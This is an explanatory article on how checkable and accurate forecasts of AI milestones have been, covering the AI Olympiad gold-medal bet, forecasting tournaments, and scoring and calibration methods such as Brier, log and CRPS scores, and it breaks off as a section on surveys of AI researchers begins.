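# How accurate have forecasts of near-term AI and neurotechnology milestones been?

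## What makes a technology forecast checkable

Technology forecasting means estimating when a machine will first do something, or how far some measure of progress will have moved by a given date. People have made such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and now also make them about neurotechnology (devices that read or stimulate the brain). Many of the forecast dates have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

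One of those forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a measured record of accuracy on earlier questions, and domain experts. They estimated when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

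Those numbers look poor, but we can judge them only because the forecasters committed to them on a question with a date and a known standard for gold. Most public statements about the future of AI can't be checked this way.

### The parts of a forecast question

A checkable forecast has four parts: an event; a deadline, or a quantity that someone will measure on a set date; a probability or a range; and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding what happened. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when someone applies those rules and announces the answer. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ask for targets that are "well specified and unambiguously evaluable", and they suspect that earlier AI forecasts did badly partly because their targets were neither. The exception they cite is a chess forecast in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995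 textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly got 1997 as the year a program would overtake Garry Kasparov. Chess has a rating scale, but there is none for general intelligence in machines, the usual target of the other forecasts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes two remarks from 2024 about when advanced AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. Both remarks may be sensible expressions of uncertainty, but neither can be scored, because no referee could show that it was wrong. If 2026 ends without powerful AI,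 Amodei said only that it *could* come, and readers can't tell whether he meant a chance of 5% or of 50%. LeCun named no year after which he would concede.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out a disagreement between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In February 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, within the contest's time limits, at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He also calculated how much evidence each outcome would provide, taking the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%. A gold medal is twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view, so it should double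 his standing relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of evidence. No gold medal is only slightly more probable on Christiano's view (0.92 against 0.84, a ratio of about 1.1), which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

Even this careful bet had ambiguities. Its conditions followed an existing public challenge, whose organisers wanted the AI released as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called that a foolish obstacle and gave his probability for the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, found another ambiguity in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market on the bet. They disagreed about whether it would count if a new model solved the 2024 problems in early 2025 without having seen them. One trader thought it should, while another pointed to the words about an AI "built before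 the IMO". Christiano ended the argument by saying that he would now judge on the 2025 contest alone. A user who asked why Manifold had closed the sweepstakes version of the market was told that its resolution criteria were "not really good enough". According to a comment under Christiano's original post, the play-money market resolved yes after he confirmed the result.

The exact conditions of a forecast can determine whether it counts as correct. OpenAI's July 2025 result on the International Math Olympiad came from what its researcher Alexander Wei called an experimental model. Wei's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, describes two exam sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. The result is strong evidence for a bet about capability, but it cannot settle Metaculus'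 *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), because OpenAI had not released the model. One bettor anticipated this problem. In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he adopted the Metaculus conditions without the open-source requirement and named a third person to adjudicate any dispute.

Good criteria are therefore fairly long. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, specifies the problem set (that of 2025), the time limits (the same as for humans), the form of the proofs (formal or informal), the kind of source that may report the result (reliable publications) and the last date for reporting it (one month after the contest). This precision also makes the question narrow. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tournament questions in general are too clear-cut to represent messy real-world decisions.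 For example, a minister who wants to know whether AI will soon transform research would learn only how likely an AI is to win a gold medal on six problems in a school contest.

### How forecasters state a forecast

Most dated forecasts are points on a curve F(t), the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by date t. F can only rise or stay level as t moves later, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050. An organiser can ask for the height of the curve at a fixed date, or for the date at which it reaches a fixed probability, usually 50%.

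Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports forecasts from the 2022 tournament both as probabilities by fixed dates and as a date with a range. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that is generally as capable as people) exists. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. For "advanced AI", which the organisers specified separately, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

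Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* gives a more detailed probability distribution. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Together, fifteen users gave a 25% chance that one would win gold before 21 June 2025, 50% before 21 November 2025 and 75% before 25 August 2026. They gave a 7.1% chance to 2030 or later.

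The form of a forecast affects what we can learn from it afterwards. If it gives the probability of an event by a certain date, we can only check whether the event happened by then. If it predicts a date, we can also measure how far off it was and in which direction. For example, the combined forecast for the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (qumeric, 2022) was 28 November 2025. Metaculus ruled that the event happened on 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

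The same is true of forecasts of quantities. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median forecast of $4.50 a kilogram for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The median shows only how far off they were. Judging whether they were overconfident also requires their range and how often they expected such ranges to contain the true value. Without that percentage, a range is as hard to check as Amodei's "could".

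### Who makes the forecasts

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper that shares its main title with the research agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, surveyed 296 researchers who had presented work at the two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. These researchers know what current systems can do, but they are not chosen for skill at prediction. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned that name by predicting well in tournaments on mostly short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and most have no special knowledge of AI. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, they made up only about 1.5% of a group that had volunteered to forecast.

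Anyone can join a platform such as Metaculus, which combines its users' entries into what it calls the community prediction. Staff there vet the questions. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) describes one Metaculus tournament with 51 questions, in which 843 people entered at least one forecast. Traders on a market like Manifold buy and sell shares in an outcome instead, and the price serves as the group's probability. Long deadlines weaken that mechanism. Soon after Christiano published his terms, a trader pushed the price of an Olympiad gold down from 58% to 40% and remarked that the position would mostly just lock up his money. (Christiano's own figure, less than 8%, was far lower than either price.)

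Company leaders choose what to forecast and usually how to word it. They have better information about unreleased systems than outsiders, but they have products to sell and investors to persuade. Their statements can also help bring about what they describe. For example, Sarma and colleagues recount how chipmakers adopted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady rate, as a roadmap and then worked to keep it true. An executive's date for the company's next achievement is partly a forecast and partly a plan, so meeting it is weaker evidence of foresight than an outsider's correct forecast of the same achievement.

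### Three kinds of milestone

A milestone is an achievement that one can date, and milestones in AI come in three kinds that are easy to run together.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the simplest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems and track progress. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes one system from another. A saturated benchmark can still resolve old forecasts, but it has little room to measure further progress.

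A score may also overstate a system's ability. Some developers tune their systems to the test, and test questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, shown MMLU questions with one answer option missing, guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly but still be wrong about the ability it was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published just before the 2025 contest, made a related distinction between Olympiad results that would produce hype and results that would give mathematicians new information.

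Feasibility milestones concern what somebody *could* build, typically in the form "a leading laboratory could do this within a year if it tried". Yudkowsky's "technical capability" is one example. Such milestones are hard to check if nobody tries to reach them, or if a company succeeds but keeps quiet, a possibility that a trader raised on the Manifold market. The referee then has to judge an experiment that no one ran or published, and two honest referees can disagree.

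The most ambitious feasibility milestone is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The usual survey definition, which Hadshar cites, is the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older, looser definition requires only that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The two definitions could be met many years apart, so a forecast of HLMI means little unless one knows which wording the forecaster saw. Even similar milestones produce very different dates. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

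The tournament's organisers tried two ways around this problem. For "advanced AI", they required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions well across many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than about 100 hours of play. For AGI, they named Bostrom as the arbiter. Both methods produce questions that can be resolved, but they change what is being forecast. A system could meet all four requirements while machines still fail at most jobs, and Bostrom's verdict would depend on his own judgment as well as on what machines can do.

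Real-world effects include revenue, adoption, job losses and regulatory approval for sale. They often leave good records in company accounts and official statistics, but they depend on customers, managers and courts as much as on engineers. The first human implant of a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a machine, is a separate milestone from approval for general sale, which may come years later or never. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's existence from its deployment and its effect on society, and their historical examples show that the later stages can be slow or fast. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right,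 so scorers have to judge each forecast against the kind of milestone its author meant.

### Why the near term is the testable part

Nobody has a track record on forecasting HLMI yet, because it has not arrived. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, all of them short-range. Longer-range forecasts are hard to check because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

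Until a distant date arrives, readers can check only whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another, and consistent answers can still be wrong by decades. Sometimes the answers conflict. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. On a question in the same survey labelled "transformative AI", they gave a median chance of about 3.8% for the same growth by 2070. These medians are inconsistent because any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth before 2100.

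There is no strong reason to assume that a forecaster who is accurate about the next year will be accurate about the next thirty. Over a year or two, a person can often do well by assuming that a measured trend will continue, but over decades, whether it will continue is what people dispute. The questions also shift from exact scores on named tests to things like general intelligence, where people disagree even about what would count. Hadshar observes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields, long ranges, or events unlike those on which they built their record. Equally, a bad miss on a benchmark does not refute a forecaster's view of 2060. The tournament's next batch of questions falls due in 2030 and includes whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

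## How accuracy and overconfidence are measured

A scoring rule is a formula that measures how good a forecast was. It takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a penalty, and a forecaster's score is the average penalty over many questions. For example, the domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The experts will receive the smaller penalty if he says so, and the superforecasters will if he doesn't.

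### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. For one question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a robot will go on sale this year. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

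According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". That was in 1950. The algebra is short. Suppose the forecaster privately believes the probability is q but states p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so she does best by stating what she believes. If she believes the probability is 80%, her expected penalty is 0.16 for answering 80% and 0.1825 for answering 95%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest answer alone has the lowest expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the same definition, except that higher scores are better.

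Suppose a tournament used a rule without this property, such as a penalty equal to the distance between p and y. Someone who believes 80% would then expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%. The tournament would therefore produce overconfident forecasts even from people whose beliefs weren't overconfident.

Two reference points help in reading a Brier score. A person who forecasts 50% on every question scores 0.25. A person who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, because the average of p² for p between 0 and 1 is one third. Metaculus' analysis of its own AI questions describes the random guesser as having no idea but thinking that they do.

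Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster doesn't score zero. If events she gives probability p happen with frequency p, her average penalty on them is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.25 at 50%. A score of 0.2 could therefore come from a poor forecaster on easy questions or an excellent one on questions that were close to coin flips.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, as in Christiano's calculation about his bet. In the robot example, the forecaster's penalty is 0.32 bits if the robot goes on sale and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. The log score is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors, as this invented series of wrong forecasts shows:

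| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

When a forecast turns out wrong, raising its stated probability from 95% to 100% hardly changes the Brier score but takes the log score from bad to infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. In the log score's favor, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the sum of log scores has a natural meaning. If the events are independent, it is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

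The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of daily solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but the worst possible log score (infinite) because it gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

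On the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and the domain experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the maximum of 1. Under the log score, the penalties are 5.4 and 3.5 bits, a gap of 1.9 bits, because the experts thought the event almost four times as likely. The log score is therefore more informative for events that forecasters considered improbable, though one such event can dominate a whole record.

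### Scoring a range

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score, or a date. For these the usual rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the answer will be x or lower, and y is the true answer, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The formula turns the forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold ("will the answer be at most x?") and adds up the Brier scores.

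In an invented example, a forecaster thinks a model will score between 60 and 80 points on a test, with every value equally likely, and it scores 75. He had given a 25% chance that the score would be 65 or lower. It wasn't, so the threshold of 65 contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. The contributions over all thresholds add up to a CRPS of about 2.9 points. A second forecaster, who spread her probability evenly between 68 and 72, gets 4.3. A third, who said 70, gets 5, since the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the truth. If the model had scored 71, the second forecaster would have done better than the first, with 0.6 against 1.7, because a narrow range gets a better CRPS than a wide one when it is in the right place.

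The log score for a range uses only the probability density at the true answer. In the example, the second forecaster would get an infinite penalty for a score of 75 because she had put no probability there, even though she was only three points out. Metaculus researchers, answering a comment on their analysis, wrote that such rules have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice.

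CRPS has no fixed reference point like the Brier score's 0.25. It is measured in the units of the question, so Metaculus first rescales each question to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a forecast that treats every answer as equally likely scores between 0.08 (if the answer is in the middle) and 0.33 (if it is at one end). On the AI questions Metaculus analysed, this forecast averaged 0.172.

Scorers must also decide when to score. If a forecaster says 40% in January and 95% in December, a week before the event, the January forecast was much harder to make. Metaculus weighted each forecast by how long it stood, so an answer held for the last two months of a three-month question counted for two thirds of the score. But a commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noticed that the site's public track-record page scored forecasts at the time of resolution by default, which gives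 a better Brier score than averaging over the question's life.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven of the events happen. The seven hits contribute 0.01 each and the three misses 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. She would have got the same score by saying 50% every time.

Since Allan Murphy's work in 1973, statisticians have split the average score into parts that help explain a result like this. For the Brier score,

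average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, here (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. It equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is what she would have scored by saying 70% every time. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. Hers is zero, because she gave every event the same probability. The sum is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25. (Older papers call the discrimination term "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

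If she makes ten more forecasts at 10% and one comes true, eight of the twenty events have happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The new forecasts are perfectly calibrated, which halves average miscalibration to 0.02. Events happened 70% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second, each 30 points from the overall 40%, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Her score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17. She is still overconfident about likely events, but her forecasts now help distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

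The solar flare forecasts show why it is useful to measure miscalibration and discrimination separately. The Korean and Dublin forecasts had similar Brier scores, but Korea's were well calibrated (a miscalibration of 0.007) and separated flare days from quiet days poorly (a discrimination of 0.035). Dublin's separated them better (0.052) but were much worse calibrated (0.034). Miscalibration is usually easier to repair, because a user can adjust the forecast probabilities afterwards, but adjusting them can't add information that the forecast lacks.

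A calibration curve shows the miscalibration part by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis against the share of those events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's curve lies along the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the events happened less often than stated. For example, the ten forecasts at 90% would sit at 70% on the vertical axis.

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* presents calibration curves for 47,548 predictions on PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts on any subject. Among users who had made only a few predictions, events given an 80–90% chance happened just 50–60% of the time.

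Chance can move a point off the diagonal even when a forecaster is well calibrated. To show how far, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce. The band is wide when there are few forecasts. Someone whose 90% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still see seven or fewer of ten come true about 7% of the time, so the invented forecaster's record is only suggestive. The curve can also change noticeably when forecasts are grouped into bins such as 80–90% and the boundaries are moved, so Dimitriadis and colleagues use an algorithm that chooses the groups from the data.

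### Overconfidence and directional bias

An overconfident forecaster's calibration curve crosses the diagonal because events she calls likely happen less often than she predicts, and events she calls unlikely happen more often. If the whole curve lies above the diagonal, she has a directional bias instead, and events happen more often than she predicts whatever probability she gives. For questions about whether AI will do something by a given date, this curve means she expects progress too late.

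A forecaster can have either fault without the other. For example, he might give a 50% chance to each of ten benchmark milestones and each of ten new AI laws. If all ten milestones arrive on time and none of the laws passes, he is perfectly calibrated overall because half the events happened, but his probabilities for the benchmarks were all too low. Averaging over mixed questions can hide the error that matters for AI forecasting, and scoring the benchmark questions separately reveals it.

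In the opposite case, a forecaster is not consistently too early or too late, but her ranges are too narrow. For example, she gives 80% ranges for ten benchmark scores. Her central estimates are right on average, but three scores fall above her ranges and three fall below. Her ranges contain four of the ten scores, when they should contain about eight.

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" more loosely. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found three meanings in the research. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes he got five. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher among others than you do. Overprecision is being too sure that your answer is right.

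On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results while wrongly believing that others did better. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to imperfect information. After a surprisingly hard quiz, people's guesses about their own scores still depend partly on what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about other people's scores depend on prior expectations even more.

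Overprecision is the meaning of overconfidence that matters for scored forecasts, and it is independent of optimism. In one of Moore and Healy's examples, a hundred students were each at least 90% sure they had scored below five out of ten, but 20% of them scored above five. The students were overprecise even though they were pessimistic. Likewise, a sceptic who is 98% sure that AI will fail at something can be as overprecise as an enthusiast who is 98% sure it will succeed. Overestimation fits better when a company leader predicts how soon his own engineers will finish.

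A single yes-or-no forecast isn't enough to separate these faults. If an engineer gives a 95% chance of finishing on time and finishes late, he may have overrated his team or been too certain of a reasonable estimate. Moore and Healy make the same criticism of much of the laboratory research, in which people rated how sure they were of individual quiz answers.

### Two tests for overconfidence

The simplest test for ranges is coverage, which compares the share of true answers that fell inside them with the stated percentage. Over twenty questions, 50% ranges should contain about ten answers, 80% ranges about sixteen and 90% ranges about eighteen. A forecaster whose ranges contained only six, ten and twelve answers would have set them too narrow at every level. If the eight answers outside her 90% ranges were split evenly above and below, she was overprecise, but if seven of the eight were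 above, she also underestimated progress.

In experiments reviewed by Moore and Healy, people answered questions such as the length of the Nile by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The ranges contained it less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, explain that people put too much probability around their favoured answer. People know they are missing information, but not how to allow for it in their ranges.

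Chance again matters when there are few questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty 90% ranges will capture fifteen or fewer answers about 4% of the time. Coverage is also easy to fake, because a forecaster can reach exactly 90% by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. Reports of coverage should therefore include CRPS, or at least the width of the ranges.

For yes-or-no forecasts the corresponding test asks whether the score would improve if every forecast moved towards 50%, or away from it. Let d be the distance of a forecast from 50% (so +0.4 for a forecast of 90%, and −0.4 for one of 10%). Multiply every d by the same factor k and find the k that gives the best Brier score. It works out as

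k = Σ d(y − 0.5) / Σ d².

A k below 1 means the forecasts were overconfident and should move towards 50%, while a k above 1 means they were underconfident and should move towards 0% or 100%. For the ten forecasts at 90%, k = 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, which moves each forecast to 70% and improves the score from 0.25 to 0.21. Metaculus reports 1 − k as an overconfidence score, so hers is 50%. With an overconfidence score of 100%, she would have done best by forecasting 50% on every question, and with a score above 100%, by moving her forecasts to the other side of 50%.

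*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* applied this test to PredictionBook users. Those who had made only one prediction had a group overconfidence score of 47.8%, compared with 5.6% for those who had made more than a hundred. Shrinking the one-time users' forecasts improved their Brier score only from 0.245 to 0.220, while the experienced users scored 0.153 without any correction. Most of the difference in Brier score therefore came from something other than overconfidence. The experienced users may have known more, or the one-time users may have picked harder questions.

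The test also misses some directional errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to ten milestones, of which nine happen, and 30% to ten others, of which five happen. Events in both groups happened 20 points more often than forecast, and fourteen happened in total when the forecasts implied ten. Yet k is exactly 1 and the overconfidence score is zero, because shrinking the forecasts would improve one half and worsen the other by the same amount. To find out whether forecasters expected AI milestones too late, an analyst also has to compare the expected and actual numbers of events.

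### Why small sets of AI questions mislead

Even a fairly calculated average score can differ substantially from a forecaster's true skill because of luck. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus researchers simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The actual score was therefore compatible with perfect calibration but didn't prove it, and Metaculus didn't claim that it did.

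That simulation treated the questions as independent, but AI questions are linked because they all depend on the pace of AI progress. If laboratories obtain more computing power than expected, or a new training method works well, scores in mathematics, programming and science can all jump in the same year. A forecaster who misjudges the pace will then get many questions wrong because of a single mistake.

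Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. With n questions, and a correlation of r between the scores on any two of them, the average is as reliable as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. For 64 questions and r = 0.1, this is 64/7.3, or about 9. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any single pair of questions, but there are 2,016 pairs. Adding more questions of the same sort hardly helps either, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

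A hypothetical forecaster who gives 80% to each of 64 events and is perfectly calibrated has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the questions are independent, luck typically moves her score by about 0.03, so it would be very surprising for her to score 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. If the questions have a correlation of 0.1, luck typically moves her score by 0.08, so she could easily score 0.25 or worse, since 0.25 is only 0.09 above her expected score.

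The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.02 the 64 questions are equivalent to 28 independent ones, and at 0.3 to only about 3. The formula also requires the correlation between scores, which can be weaker than the correlation between outcomes. If a forecaster thought some milestones likely and others unlikely, a year of fast progress improves her score on the first group and worsens it on the second. A single surprise also has less effect on a question set that mixes subjects. The 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament included bioweapons, nuclear weapons and carbon capture, which a surprise in AI would barely affect, but the AI questions among them are a much smaller set.

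Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024) proposes giving related questions less weight. Each of N logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions about different thresholds for the same quantity then count as 1.5 questions, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. When Metaculus applied these weights to a tournament for AI forecasting programs, one program rose from 13th place to 6th. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than a hundred questions. Metaculus concedes that the weights are partly a matter of judgment, but rankings that change this much under a reasonable change of weights weren't measuring much skill.

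Accuracy scores also depend heavily on which questions are asked. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), seven AI models forecast the same questions, and the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while the model accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share well, and human forecasters may differ more from one another than these models do. Still, the result is a reason not to compare scores from different tournaments.

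Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can mislead. PredictionBook users averaged 0.162 on forecasts with less than a year to run and 0.140 on forecasts of more than five years, where a lower score is better. This is more likely because they asked different questions about the distant future, including more that they could safely answer "no", than because the distant future is easier to predict. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a fair test needs a set of questions that is representative of real forecasting tasks and difficult enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones, but not so difficult that everyone does badly. Few collections of AI questions meet that standard, since people tend to write questions about whichever benchmark is in the news.

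Timing distorts scores more subtly. A question such as "will this happen before 2034?" can resolve yes at any moment, but it can resolve no only at the end. Metaculus gives the hypothetical example of a ten-year tournament with 100 such questions, each with a true probability of 20%. After one year, about two events have happened, and only those questions have resolved. A perfect forecaster who said 20% on every question has a Brier score of 0.64, while an over-optimistic forecaster who said 50% has 0.25 and leads. The over-optimistic forecaster stays ahead for nine years. When the remaining questions resolve no, the perfect forecaster's score improves to 0.16 and the other's is still 0.25.

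This early-resolution bias affects any list of AI milestones that have already happened. Metaculus' informatics Olympiad question, which resolved almost ten months before the forecast date, is on such a list because the event happened. A milestone that everyone expected in 2025 but that still hasn't happened may be missing. As a result, forecasters will look too pessimistic about AI even if they weren't. Metaculus corrects for this by excluding every question until its scheduled end. For questions that ask for a date, an analyst can instead add up the probabilities that forecasters gave to each event happening by today, including both open and closed questions. If the probabilities for forty questions add up to ten and only six of the events have happened, forecasters expected progress too soon, even if all six came before their median forecast dates.

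Some outcomes also depend on who judges the question. Anyone can judge a question on PredictionBook, while moderators do it on Metaculus. If a forecaster gave 95% to a milestone and the ruling changes from yes to no, her penalty on that question rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. In a set of twenty questions, that raises her average by 0.045, which is as large as many real differences between forecasters. Dropping disputed questions can also bias the results. Disputes tend to arise when a system almost met the conditions or met them in an unexpected way, and those are the cases where forecasts of the pace of AI are most worth testing.

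### What to compare a score with

Question difficulty affects scores so much that a score is hard to interpret without a comparison on the same questions. One such comparison is the uncertainty term in the Brier decomposition, which is the score of someone who knew only how often the events would happen. Of the events predicted by the less active PredictionBook users, 41% happened, and saying 41% every time would have scored 0.242. The users who made a single prediction scored slightly worse, at 0.245. This comparison is a little unfair to them because nobody knew the 41% figure in advance.

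Better baselines are rules that a person could have followed at the time. For a quantity, the weakest is to assume no change, and a stronger one is to extrapolate the trend. Suppose a model scores 44 on a benchmark one year and 60 the next. An expert forecasts 70 for the third year, and the result is 78. Her error of 8 points is much smaller than the 18 points from assuming no change, but extending the trend would have given 76, an error of 2. One question can't establish whether she has skill, and trends do break. Over a set of questions, though, this comparison separates insight into AI from simply noticing that scores have been rising.

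The third option is to compare forecasts with other people's. Metaculus does this only on questions that both sides answered, because the choice of questions can affect the rankings. One program ranked 40th among the AI forecasters but first when Metaculus compared each program with a panel of professional human forecasters. One reason was a question about a music award, where the program gave the eventual winner a 1% chance. That forecast counted only in the AI ranking, since the professionals hadn't answered the question. More generally, Metaculus attributes the differences between the two rankings to noise. The program's first place also meant little, since the 95% interval for its average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to +28 points.

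Comparing two groups of forecasters doesn't show whether both did well or both did badly if they turn out equally accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament. Judging how well they did requires comparing their forecasts with something simpler, such as an extended trend line.

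## Surveys of AI researchers compared with outcomes

In 2016, machine-learning researchers forecast when AI would reach various milestones, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in May and June 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at the two large machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that has since repeated the survey three times.

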